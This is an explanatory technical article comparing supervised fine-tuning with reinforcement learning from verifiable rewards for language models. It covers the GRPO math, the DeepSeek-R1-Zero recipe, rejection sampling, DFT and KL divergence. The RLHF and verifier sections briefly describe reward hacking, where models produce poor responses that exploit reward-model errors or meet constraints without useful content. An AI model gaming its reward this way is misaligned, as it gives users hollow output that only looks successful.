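# Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards and Supervised Fine-Tuning of Language Models

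## What are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways to train a language model further after it has learned from a very large body of general text. In SFT, developers give the model finished answers, and training raises the probability of every word in them. In RLVR, the model produces its own answers, a computer program checks each one, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. The name RLVR dates from November 2024, although the idea is older. The method soon became a standard part of training models for mathematics and programming.

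A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To write, it draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across web pages, books and code. After each batch, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually followed slightly more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

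Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might respond with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is a plausible continuation. Post-training is everything developers do next to make such a model useful, and it includes both SFT and RLVR.

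### One problem, two kinds of training

Suppose a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many rolls remain? The answer is 73.

For SFT, someone has to supply a complete solution, for example "14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 95 = 73. The answer is 73." Training takes the question as given and raises the probability of each token of the solution in turn. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of questions paired with good responses, and developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the calculation. Nothing in the procedure tests whether 73 is right, so a demonstration with the error 14 × 12 = 158 would pull the model towards 158 just as strongly. The procedure also doesn't reward a tendency to compute 14 × 12 another way, such as 140 + 28, because the target is this particular text. People wrote many of the early demonstrations, but developers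 now rely largely on text from other language models.

For RLVR, the dataset holds only the question, the number 73 and a short program for checking answers. The model writes several complete attempts, known as rollouts, which differ because it draws tokens at random. Suppose it writes four. The first computes 14 × 12 = 168 and ends on 73. The second computes the product as 140 + 28 and also ends on 73. The third gets 158 for the product and ends on 63, and the fourth leaves out the subtraction and ends on 168. The program finds the final number in each attempt, compares it with 73 and returns 1, 1, 0 and 0. Training then makes the two successful attempts more probable and, in most versions of the method, the two failures less probable. The model writes new attempts with its slightly altered parameters, and the cycle repeats.

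Researchers call the model in this loop the policy, meaning the probability distribution over all the texts it might write for a given prompt. The checking program is called the verifier. The working before the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a reward that depends only on the end result is an outcome reward. In the bakery example, the verifier never examines the working. Lambert writes that a simple text search can extract the final answer "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

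SFT typically goes through its examples once or twice, whereas RLVR can return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert. The model writes new attempts on each pass, which makes the repetition less of a drawback. But the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, the rewards provide no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

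### What can serve as a verifier

The bakery problem needs only an answer matcher, the simplest kind of verifier. Code needs a different kind, because many programs can do the same job correctly. Developers run the model's program against unit tests, which pair inputs with their correct outputs. Lambert's example is a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and one test checks that the tenth is 55. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

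A proof checker, such as the one built into the Lean programming language, is stricter than either of these because it checks every step of a formal proof. However, it does not check the ordinary prose that a model may write before the proof, which can be of any length. Format rules are the least strict, since they test only the layout of a response. For example, a format rule may require the reasoning to appear between two markers and the answer to come after them.

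The first dataset to carry the name RLVR, assembled by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) for *Tülu 3*, combined two of these types in 29,946 prompts. Roughly half came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. For these, the verifier extracts the final answer and checks that it exactly matches the reference answer. The other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a required length, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. The group first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, Lambert recalls, but dropped that name because a program can often check an answer in domains where no single true answer exists.

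RLVR differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that made ChatGPT possible, mainly in using a verifier instead of a reward model to score responses. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second language model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores the responses of the model being trained. For a request such as "Explain the concept of opportunity cost", there is no obvious alternative, because a good explanation has to be clear and helpful as well as accurate, and no program can check these qualities against a stored answer. But a reward model only approximates people's preferences, and the model being trained learns to exploit its errors by producing poor responses that score highly, which researchers call reward hacking.

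Lambert and colleagues tested adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's. On GSM8K the verifier alone gave better results, and the combination made average performance across other tests noisier. Verifiers do not remove the problem entirely. In the same experiments, scores on other tasks tended to fall as training moved the model further from its starting point, and the model sometimes over-optimised for the constraints at the expense of the response. Lambert describes models as robust to this in mathematics and code. That may well be right, since it is much easier to meet a word count with a response that has no useful content than to reach the right number by luck.

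### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Lambert describes adjusting a system based on whether its answer was correct as "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". Researchers applied this to language models' reasoning in several steps, the first of which looks more like supervised fine-tuning.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions, kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. They assumed that reasoning is better when it leads to a correct answer, and did not check the steps separately. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 89.5% accuracy at adding numbers of up to five digits after 16 rounds. With only a few worked examples in its prompt, the same model had scored under 1% on two-digit sums, and a version trained on 10,000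 sums without reasoning reached 76.3%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the method scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

STaR falls between the two methods. Each round is ordinary fine-tuning, but on text that the model wrote and that passed a check. Zelikman and colleagues show that this procedure approximates a standard reinforcement-learning update in which failed attempts receive zero reward. As a result, problems the model could not solve contributed no training signal, and progress eventually stopped. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer to a failed problem, asked it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and then trained it on this reasoning as though it had never received the hint.

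*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the DeepSeek algorithm behind much later work. GRPO compares each rollout's score with the average score of several rollouts for the same question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm at the time, needs an additional network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out, and that network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need this network. With 64 rollouts per question on about 144,000 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A learned reward model scored the rollouts, so this run was not RLVR in the strict sense.

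In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for the strongest high-school students in the United States, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason on each problem. The announcement credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but does not disclose the reward. Lambert nonetheless counts o1 among the first successful uses of RLVR.

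Two months later, *Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR and published an open recipe for it. Tülu 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and RLVR was the last stage of their training, after SFT and training on preferences. The gains from RLVR were modest. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6% and its MATH score from 42.0% to 43.7%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%. These results suggested that RLVR was a way to refine a model that other methods had already trained.

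### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

That impression soon changed. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model post-trained only with reinforcement learning. It has since become the standard example of RLVR, partly because its training recipe is so short.

The developers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped SFT altogether. A brief template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and it gave no advice about how to reason. They kept it bare on purpose, so that they could observe what reinforcement learning would produce by itself. The reward had two components of equal weight:

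- an accuracy reward, which compared the final answer of a mathematics problem with the known one, or compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases;
- a format reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

DeepSeek decided not to use any learned reward model. Its developers had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them partway through would have required more computation and complicated the process.

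The developers then trained the model with GRPO. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The developers allowed longer outputs from step 8,200. Responses had already been growing from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no part of the reward was for length. The model also began to revisit earlier steps in its reasoning and try alternative approaches, without having been trained on demonstrations of either at this stage.

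The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 2 to about 12 correct answers on a 15-question exam. The first version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. R1-Zero did less well at programming. In the paper's first version, it scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, compared with 63.4% for an early version of o1. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and DeepSeek used SFT again for DeepSeek-R1, the model it released alongside R1-Zero.

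DeepSeek argues in its supplement that human-written solutions are imperfect targets for SFT because they tend to omit the reflection and checking that help a model reach the answer. A model that imitates them may explore less and miss better strategies, so DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT. R1-Zero did very well, which gives the argument some support, but a single run without SFT cannot show that SFT would have done harm.

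R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but every accuracy reward depended on a known answer or a set of tests, so the paper's description of reasoning that develops "without any supervised data" is true only of demonstrations. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had also been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code. According to the supplement, this data included many worked solutions, along with web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. The supplement says this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then select among.

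### Use in 2026

Other developers followed quickly. Lambert, writing in November 2026, lists more than two dozen technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Most describe some form of reinforcement learning, though a few models relied on SFT only. The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning has also grown. For DeepSeek-R1, it took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of what pretraining had required. By 2026, researchers studying how the method scales were using between 10,000 and 100,000 hours for single experiments.

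The developers of several large open models of 2026 train separate specialist models for different domains, each with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then distil the specialists into a single model. Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten. Training recipes still vary considerably between laboratories, and the companies behind the leading closed models do not publish theirs in full. Lambert nonetheless calls reinforcement learning "a load-bearing component of frontier model training".

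## How does each method change the model, token by token?

SFT and RLVR both change a model by raising or lowering the probability of individual tokens, given the text before them. Both updates are built from the gradient of each token's log probability. The methods differ in who wrote the token, how much weight it gets in training, and whether that weight can be negative.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

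Take a prompt and a demonstration of T tokens. Call the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens, each in view of the text before it, p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T. The SFT loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

The product of the p's is the probability that the model would write the whole demonstration unaided, so L is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, L is measured in nats. A demonstrated token adds 0.105 nats to L if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 4.605 nats, about 44 times as much, if the model gave it probability 0.01.

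*Marco DeepResearch* (2026) excludes both the prompt and tool outputs from the loss by multiplying the loss terms for those tokens by 0 and all others by 1. This gives every token a weight, which in plain SFT is always 1 for demonstrated tokens.

The optimiser reduces the loss by stepping against its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. For a single token, this step points along ∇ log p, the direction in which the token's log probability rises fastest. An SFT update sums ∇ log p over the tokens in the demonstration.

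Although SFT weights every demonstrated token equally, it changes the model more on some tokens than on others. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, by exponentiating the scores and scaling the results so that they sum to 1. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that if the model gives the demonstrated token probability p, SFT pushes that token's logit up by 1 − p and pushes every other token's logit down by that token's own probability. At p = 0.9 the upward push is 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. The push is therefore largest for the demonstrated tokens that the model found least likely, and it shrinks as the model learns them.

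In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trace both the strength and the fragility of SFT to this pattern. SFT pushes the model equally hard toward an unlikely token whether the token carries something the model needs to learn, is a mistake, or is an arbitrary choice of words where the model had a good alternative.

### The policy gradient

RLVR has no demonstration to fit. Its objective is the expected reward,

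J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every response y that the model could write to the prompt, π(y) is the probability that it writes y, and r(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it does not. With these rewards J is simply the model's success rate. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. The verifier is also an ordinary program, with no gradient to follow.

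A short piece of calculus gets around both obstacles. Only π depends on the model's parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). The chain rule gives ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), which rearranges to ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). Substituting this into the sum produces the policy gradient:

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

Each term now carries the factor π(y), the probability of sampling y, so the sum is an average over responses the model writes. Developers estimate it by sampling rollouts from the model, multiplying each rollout's ∇ log π(y) by its reward, and averaging the results. The verdict enters the calculation only as this numerical reward. Because log π(y) is a sum of token log probabilities, the update is again a weighted sum of ∇ log p over tokens. Lambert writes every policy-gradient algorithm for language models in this form.

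With rewards of 0 and 1 as the weights, failed rollouts would have no effect. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward, and use r − b, the advantage, as the weight. Rollouts with rewards below b then get a negative weight. For any fixed b, the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. The subtracted term is b Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline also reduces the noise that comes from estimating the average update with a handful of rollouts.

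| | SFT | RLVR with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tokens | A person or another model, before training | The model being trained, during training |
| Weight on each token | 1 | The advantage of the whole rollout |
| Can the weight be negative? | No | Yes |

A negative weight reverses the direction of the logit update. The sampled token's logit falls and the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain most. This update is less specific than one from a demonstration. If the model wrote 14 × 12 = 158, a negative weight makes 158 less likely but doesn't identify 168 as the right number, as a demonstration would.

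### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

GRPO computes the advantage of a rollout as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for one problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct rollout and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

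Every token of a correct rollout gets the weight +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. In the bakery problem, where two of four attempts succeeded, the weights are +1 and −1. The attempt that found 168 rolls but forgot to subtract those sold gets −1 on all its tokens, including the ones that state the correct product. Similarly, a meaningless sentence in a successful attempt gets +1. PPO can give different tokens different weights because it has an additional network that predicts the final reward from each point in the text. GRPO removes this network, so it can't vary the weights within an attempt.

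*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that GRPO's update for one problem is the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k)) / G, where k is the number of correct rollouts and G is the total. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the rewards. For groups of eight, it is 0.433 with two correct rollouts and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with four.

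If all eight sampled answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick find that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with recorded success rates.

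Larger groups of rollouts help most on difficult problems. For a problem the model solves half the time, 11 rollouts produce on average 95% of the update that unlimited rollouts would. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts, and eight rollouts produce only about half of the update that unlimited rollouts would.

### Importance ratios, clipping and the KL penalty

The policy gradient assumes that the current model generated the rollouts. Generating them is slow, so developers often take one to four optimisation steps on each batch, according to Lambert. From the second step on, the model being updated differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. To correct for this, PPO and GRPO multiply each token's weight by the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it.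 If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.22, its ratio is 1.1 and its weight becomes 1.1 times its advantage.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. A common setting allows ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, its weight drops to zero once its ratio passes 1.2, so a token that began with probability 0.20 gets no further push above 0.24. If the advantage is negative, the weight drops to zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. A token whose probability has moved in the unwanted direction keeps its full weight, whatever its ratio.

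This still allows a very large negative weight on a token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen sharply. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) therefore adds a second limit to its GRPO set-up, which removes such a token from the update when its ratio exceeds 3.

On the first step after sampling, all ratios equal 1, so clipping does nothing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a training run can therefore have clipping switched on without it ever taking effect.

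Some developers also penalise drift from a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) gives the full RLVR objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

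The usual GRPO version of this penalty in effect adds β(p₀/p − 1) to each token's weight, where p₀ is the token's probability under the reference model and p is its current probability. With β = 0.01, a token's weight falls by 0.009 if the token has become ten times as likely as under the reference, and rises by 0.09 if it has become a tenth as likely. These changes are small next to advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, but they apply at every step, even to tokens in unanimous groups, where the advantage is zero.

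### Changes since GRPO

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") and DAPO ("Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization") are two widely used variants of GRPO, both from 2025, that change the weights in different ways.

Dr. GRPO and DAPO both change how GRPO handles length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout, so it divides the weight of 1.73 by the rollout's length. Each token of a correct 200-token solution gets 0.0087, and each token of a correct 2,000-token solution gets 0.00087. GRPO divides the penalty for wrong answers in the same way, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. With either change, the weight on a token no longer depends on the length of its own rollout.

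Dr. GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which changes how much the model learns from problems of different difficulty. The table below shows the weights for groups of eight, before any adjustment for length. The last two columns show the multiplier in Bay and Yearick's formula.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO weights (correct / wrong) | Dr. GRPO weights (correct / wrong) | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
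|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, a problem that one rollout in eight solves has 66% of the multiplier of an evenly split problem, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training", which introduced Dr. GRPO, treats GRPO's extra emphasis on very hard and very easy problems as a bias. Lambert is less sure that removing it is an improvement, because the model may have the most to learn from problems that only one rollout solves. However, dividing by the standard deviation weights very easy problems as heavily as very hard ones, and the case for emphasizing easy problems is weaker.

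DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward, and samples more problems to fill the batch. It also raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. The higher limit matters most for rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 within one batch, so a correct but unusual step may need many batches to become common. Two later algorithms change the importance ratio itself. CISPO caps the ratio but never sets a token's weight to zero, and GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response because the reward also applies to the whole response.

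*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company JetBrains combined these techniques to train a 12-billion-parameter model. The developers sample 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems per step and drop any group whose rollouts all receive the same reward. From each remaining rollout's reward, they subtract the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, and they do not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with two successes, this would give each success a weight of +0.86 and each failure a weight of −0.29. They let ratios range from 0.8 to 1.28 and set the KL penalty to zero.

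The rollouts come from separate machines, whose software can compute slightly different probabilities than the training software does from identical parameters. To correct for this, the developers also multiply each token's weight by the ratio of the two probabilities, and discard the token if the ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5.

They also adjusted the reward because the version of Mellum2 that was supposed to answer briefly had begun to reason at length in its answers, using many words like "wait" and "hmm". They reduced the reward for each correct rollout according to how many such words it contained. Near the end of training, mathematics rollouts averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The penalty lowered the reward for the whole rollout rather than for individual tokens, but the words still became rare because they appeared more often in rollouts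 with lower rewards.

The Mellum2 developers say that recent large open systems have converged on omitting the KL penalty, and Lambert also sees its use declining. But *Mind the Domain Gap* (November 2026) still uses it, with β = 0.01, and *Marco DeepResearch* includes it in its objective.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

Ordinary SFT on the model's own responses that pass a check, as in each round of STaR, is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For the group of eight, every token of the two correct rollouts gets weight 1 and every token of the six wrong ones gets weight 0.

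Rejection-sampling fine-tuning weights tokens exactly as the policy gradient does with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. If the current model wrote the rollouts, the average update is therefore the same as in RLVR with a fixed baseline, even though no weights are negative. The lack of negative weights does make individual updates noisier. When all eight rollouts in a group are correct, GRPO doesn't change the model, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in them, including incidental choices of wording. These effects would cancel out over many groups, but they don't within a single batch.

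Practice departs from this ideal in two ways. Developers often sample the dataset once, from the starting model, and then train on it for many steps, so the rollouts soon no longer come from the current model. They may also keep a fixed number of correct solutions for each solved problem, which gives hard problems relatively more weight than the policy gradient does. Under the policy gradient, a problem that the model rarely solves has little influence because it contributes few correct rollouts.

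In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model. They sampled four responses to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%, while GRPO with four rollouts per question reached 32.0%. GRPO used both fresh rollouts and negative weights, so we can't tell from this result alone which of them produced the advantage.

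### Fine-tuning on outside text as reinforcement learning

SFT on somebody else's solutions can also take the form of a policy gradient, at the price of a strange weight. Let y* be the demonstration. Wu and colleagues define a reward of 1 for a response that matches y* token for token and 0 for every other response, and divide this reward by π(y*), the probability that the model writes y*. The average over the model's own rollouts is then

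π(y*) × (1 / π(y*)) × ∇ log π(y*) = ∇ log π(y*)

which is the SFT update for y*. The model would almost never produce the demonstration by itself, and the huge weight exactly makes up for that. If a solution has 25 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the model would write it about once in 34 million attempts, and the weight is 34 million.

Wu and colleagues argue that this weight is the flaw in SFT. In their account, less probable demonstrations get larger implicit rewards, which makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit to rare text. The algebra is correct, but it makes the problem look worse than it is, because the rarity of the match cancels the factor of 34 million in any actual SFT step. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) finds the same factor for single tokens, where it comes from the logarithm: ∇ log p = ∇p / p. Most of it cancels there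 too, since ∇p is small when p is small, and the push on the demonstrated token's logit never exceeds 1. Unlikely tokens still get the strongest push, which is the milder pattern that Li and colleagues describe.

The proposed correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), takes one line of code. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability p and treats p as a constant when computing the gradient. Since p ∇ log p = ∇p, the update now follows the gradient of the token's probability instead of its log-probability. The push on the token's logit changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p). It falls from 0.10 to 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, and from 0.99 to 0.0099 for one with probability 0.01. DFT therefore has little effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

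Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and measured average accuracy on the same five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
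| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on the hardest tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 6.7% to 2.5% on AIME 2024 after SFT, but rose to 8.6% after DFT. When Wu and colleagues applied DFT to 140,000 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's own correct rollouts, the model's average reached 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO. However, their GRPO run used only four rollouts per question, and the rollouts in such small groups are often all correct or all wrong.

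The gains are large, but they don't confirm the theory that led to them. The theory is derived for whole responses, so it strictly implies multiplying the loss by the probability of the entire demonstration. Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and obtained 15.8%, no better than the untrained model, because these probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remains. Only the token-by-token version worked. The results fit at least as well with the more modest explanation that DFT interferes less with what a model already knows. The Qwen model could already do much of this mathematics, as its improvement under GRPO without any outside solutions suggests. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, which a solution seldom depends on.

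The same explanation implies that DFT should fail at teaching new facts, because learning one requires raising the probability of an output that is currently unlikely. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from nearly the same view of SFT, as a policy gradient with a reward that is always 1 and a baseline of zero, but proposes using the model's current success rate on the problem as the baseline. A demonstration for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time then gets a weight of 0.1, and one for a problem that it never solves keeps the full weight of 1. This method therefore reduces the weight on problems the model can already solve, while DFT reduces it on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

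Neither remedy can give a demonstrated token a negative weight. Li and colleagues point out that DFT and several similar methods can weaken the push towards a harmful token but never reverse it. Their alternative, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT and freezes the resulting changes to the model. It then trains small controls that strengthen, weaken or reverse those changes for each token, solely to make the model's predictions more confident. On three Qwen models, SCALE scored between 1.9 and 6.1 percentage points higher than DFT in mathematics.

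### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Researchers often summarise the contrast between SFT and RLVR in terms of KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. For a target distribution P and a model Q, the forward divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

and the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), swaps the two. The forward version averages over texts from the target, so it is large when the model gives little probability to something that the target contains. The reverse version averages over the model's own texts and is large when the model writes things that the target almost never contains.

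Suppose the target solves a problem by one method 49.5% of the time, by a second method 49.5% of the time, and writes nonsense the remaining 1% of the time. A narrow model uses the first method 98% of the time, uses the second method 1% of the time, and writes nonsense 1% of the time. A broad model uses each method 35% of the time and writes nonsense the other 30% of the time.

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
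|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though that model writes a lot of nonsense, because the narrow model almost never uses one of the target's methods. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model because it rarely writes anything the target would not.

SFT corresponds to the forward direction of the KL divergence. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the loss at each position as KL(target ‖ prediction). The target gives the actual next token a probability of 1, so all the other terms are zero and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token.

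RLVR with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence from the trained model to a target distribution. The target is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the weight of the penalty. This is the reference model with its correct answers made more probable. Expected reward minus the penalty equals −β times the divergence, plus a constant, so maximising this objective minimises the divergence.

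In ordinary use, the two methods differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence, and the choice of target can matter more. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on rollouts from the reference model targets the reference distribution restricted to correct answers. RLVR with a small β has almost the same target, since at β = 0.01 the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Within that target, two correct solutions keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. A model that matched the target perfectly would bring both divergences to zero and still solve problems in a variety of ways, so the direction matters only while the model falls short of the target.

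Many 2026 recipes set β to zero, which leaves no target distribution. A model that always computes 14 × 12 the same way and a model that alternates between two ways both earn the full reward. Training can produce either one, depending on the starting model, chance in the early rollouts, and details such as clipping.

The description also overstates how much variety SFT preserves, because an SFT dataset typically contains one demonstration per prompt. For the bakery problem, the target is then a single text, with no second method for the model to preserve. The forward direction encourages variety only to the extent that demonstrations for similar problems differ.

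## Why can gibberish before the answer go unpenalised?

When the reward depends only on the final answer, RLVR makes an unreadable reasoning trace less likely only if it leads to a correct answer less often than the alternatives do. If it leads to a correct answer equally often, the average update doesn't change its probability. SFT on readable demonstrations does lower it, because SFT lowers the probability of anything that differs from the demonstration.

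### Splitting a rollout into trace and answer

Divide each rollout into a reasoning trace z and a final answer a. The model writes z with probability π(z) and then writes a with probability π(a|z). The verifier checks only a, and returns r(a), which is 1 or 0. Let q(z) be the chance that the model answers correctly once it has written z:

q(z) = Σ π(a|z) r(a)

The sum runs over all possible answers. The model's overall success rate is the average of q over the traces it might write:

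J = Σ π(z) q(z)

The product rule, together with the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, gives the gradient:

∇J = Σ π(z) q(z) ∇ log π(z) + Σ π(z) ∇q(z)

The first sum changes which traces the model writes, and the second changes how it answers after each one. In the first sum, a trace's weight depends only on q(z), so a clear derivation and a string of unrelated words get the same weight if they have the same q.

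Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, turned this result into a training method called VeriFree. If a problem has exactly one correct answer string, q(z) is the probability that the model gives to that string after z, and it can be calculated directly. VeriFree has the model write a trace, appends the reference answer, and uses that answer's probability as the reward for the trace. On average, this produces the same update as a verifier would. In practice, the score of a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a separate language model as the verifier.

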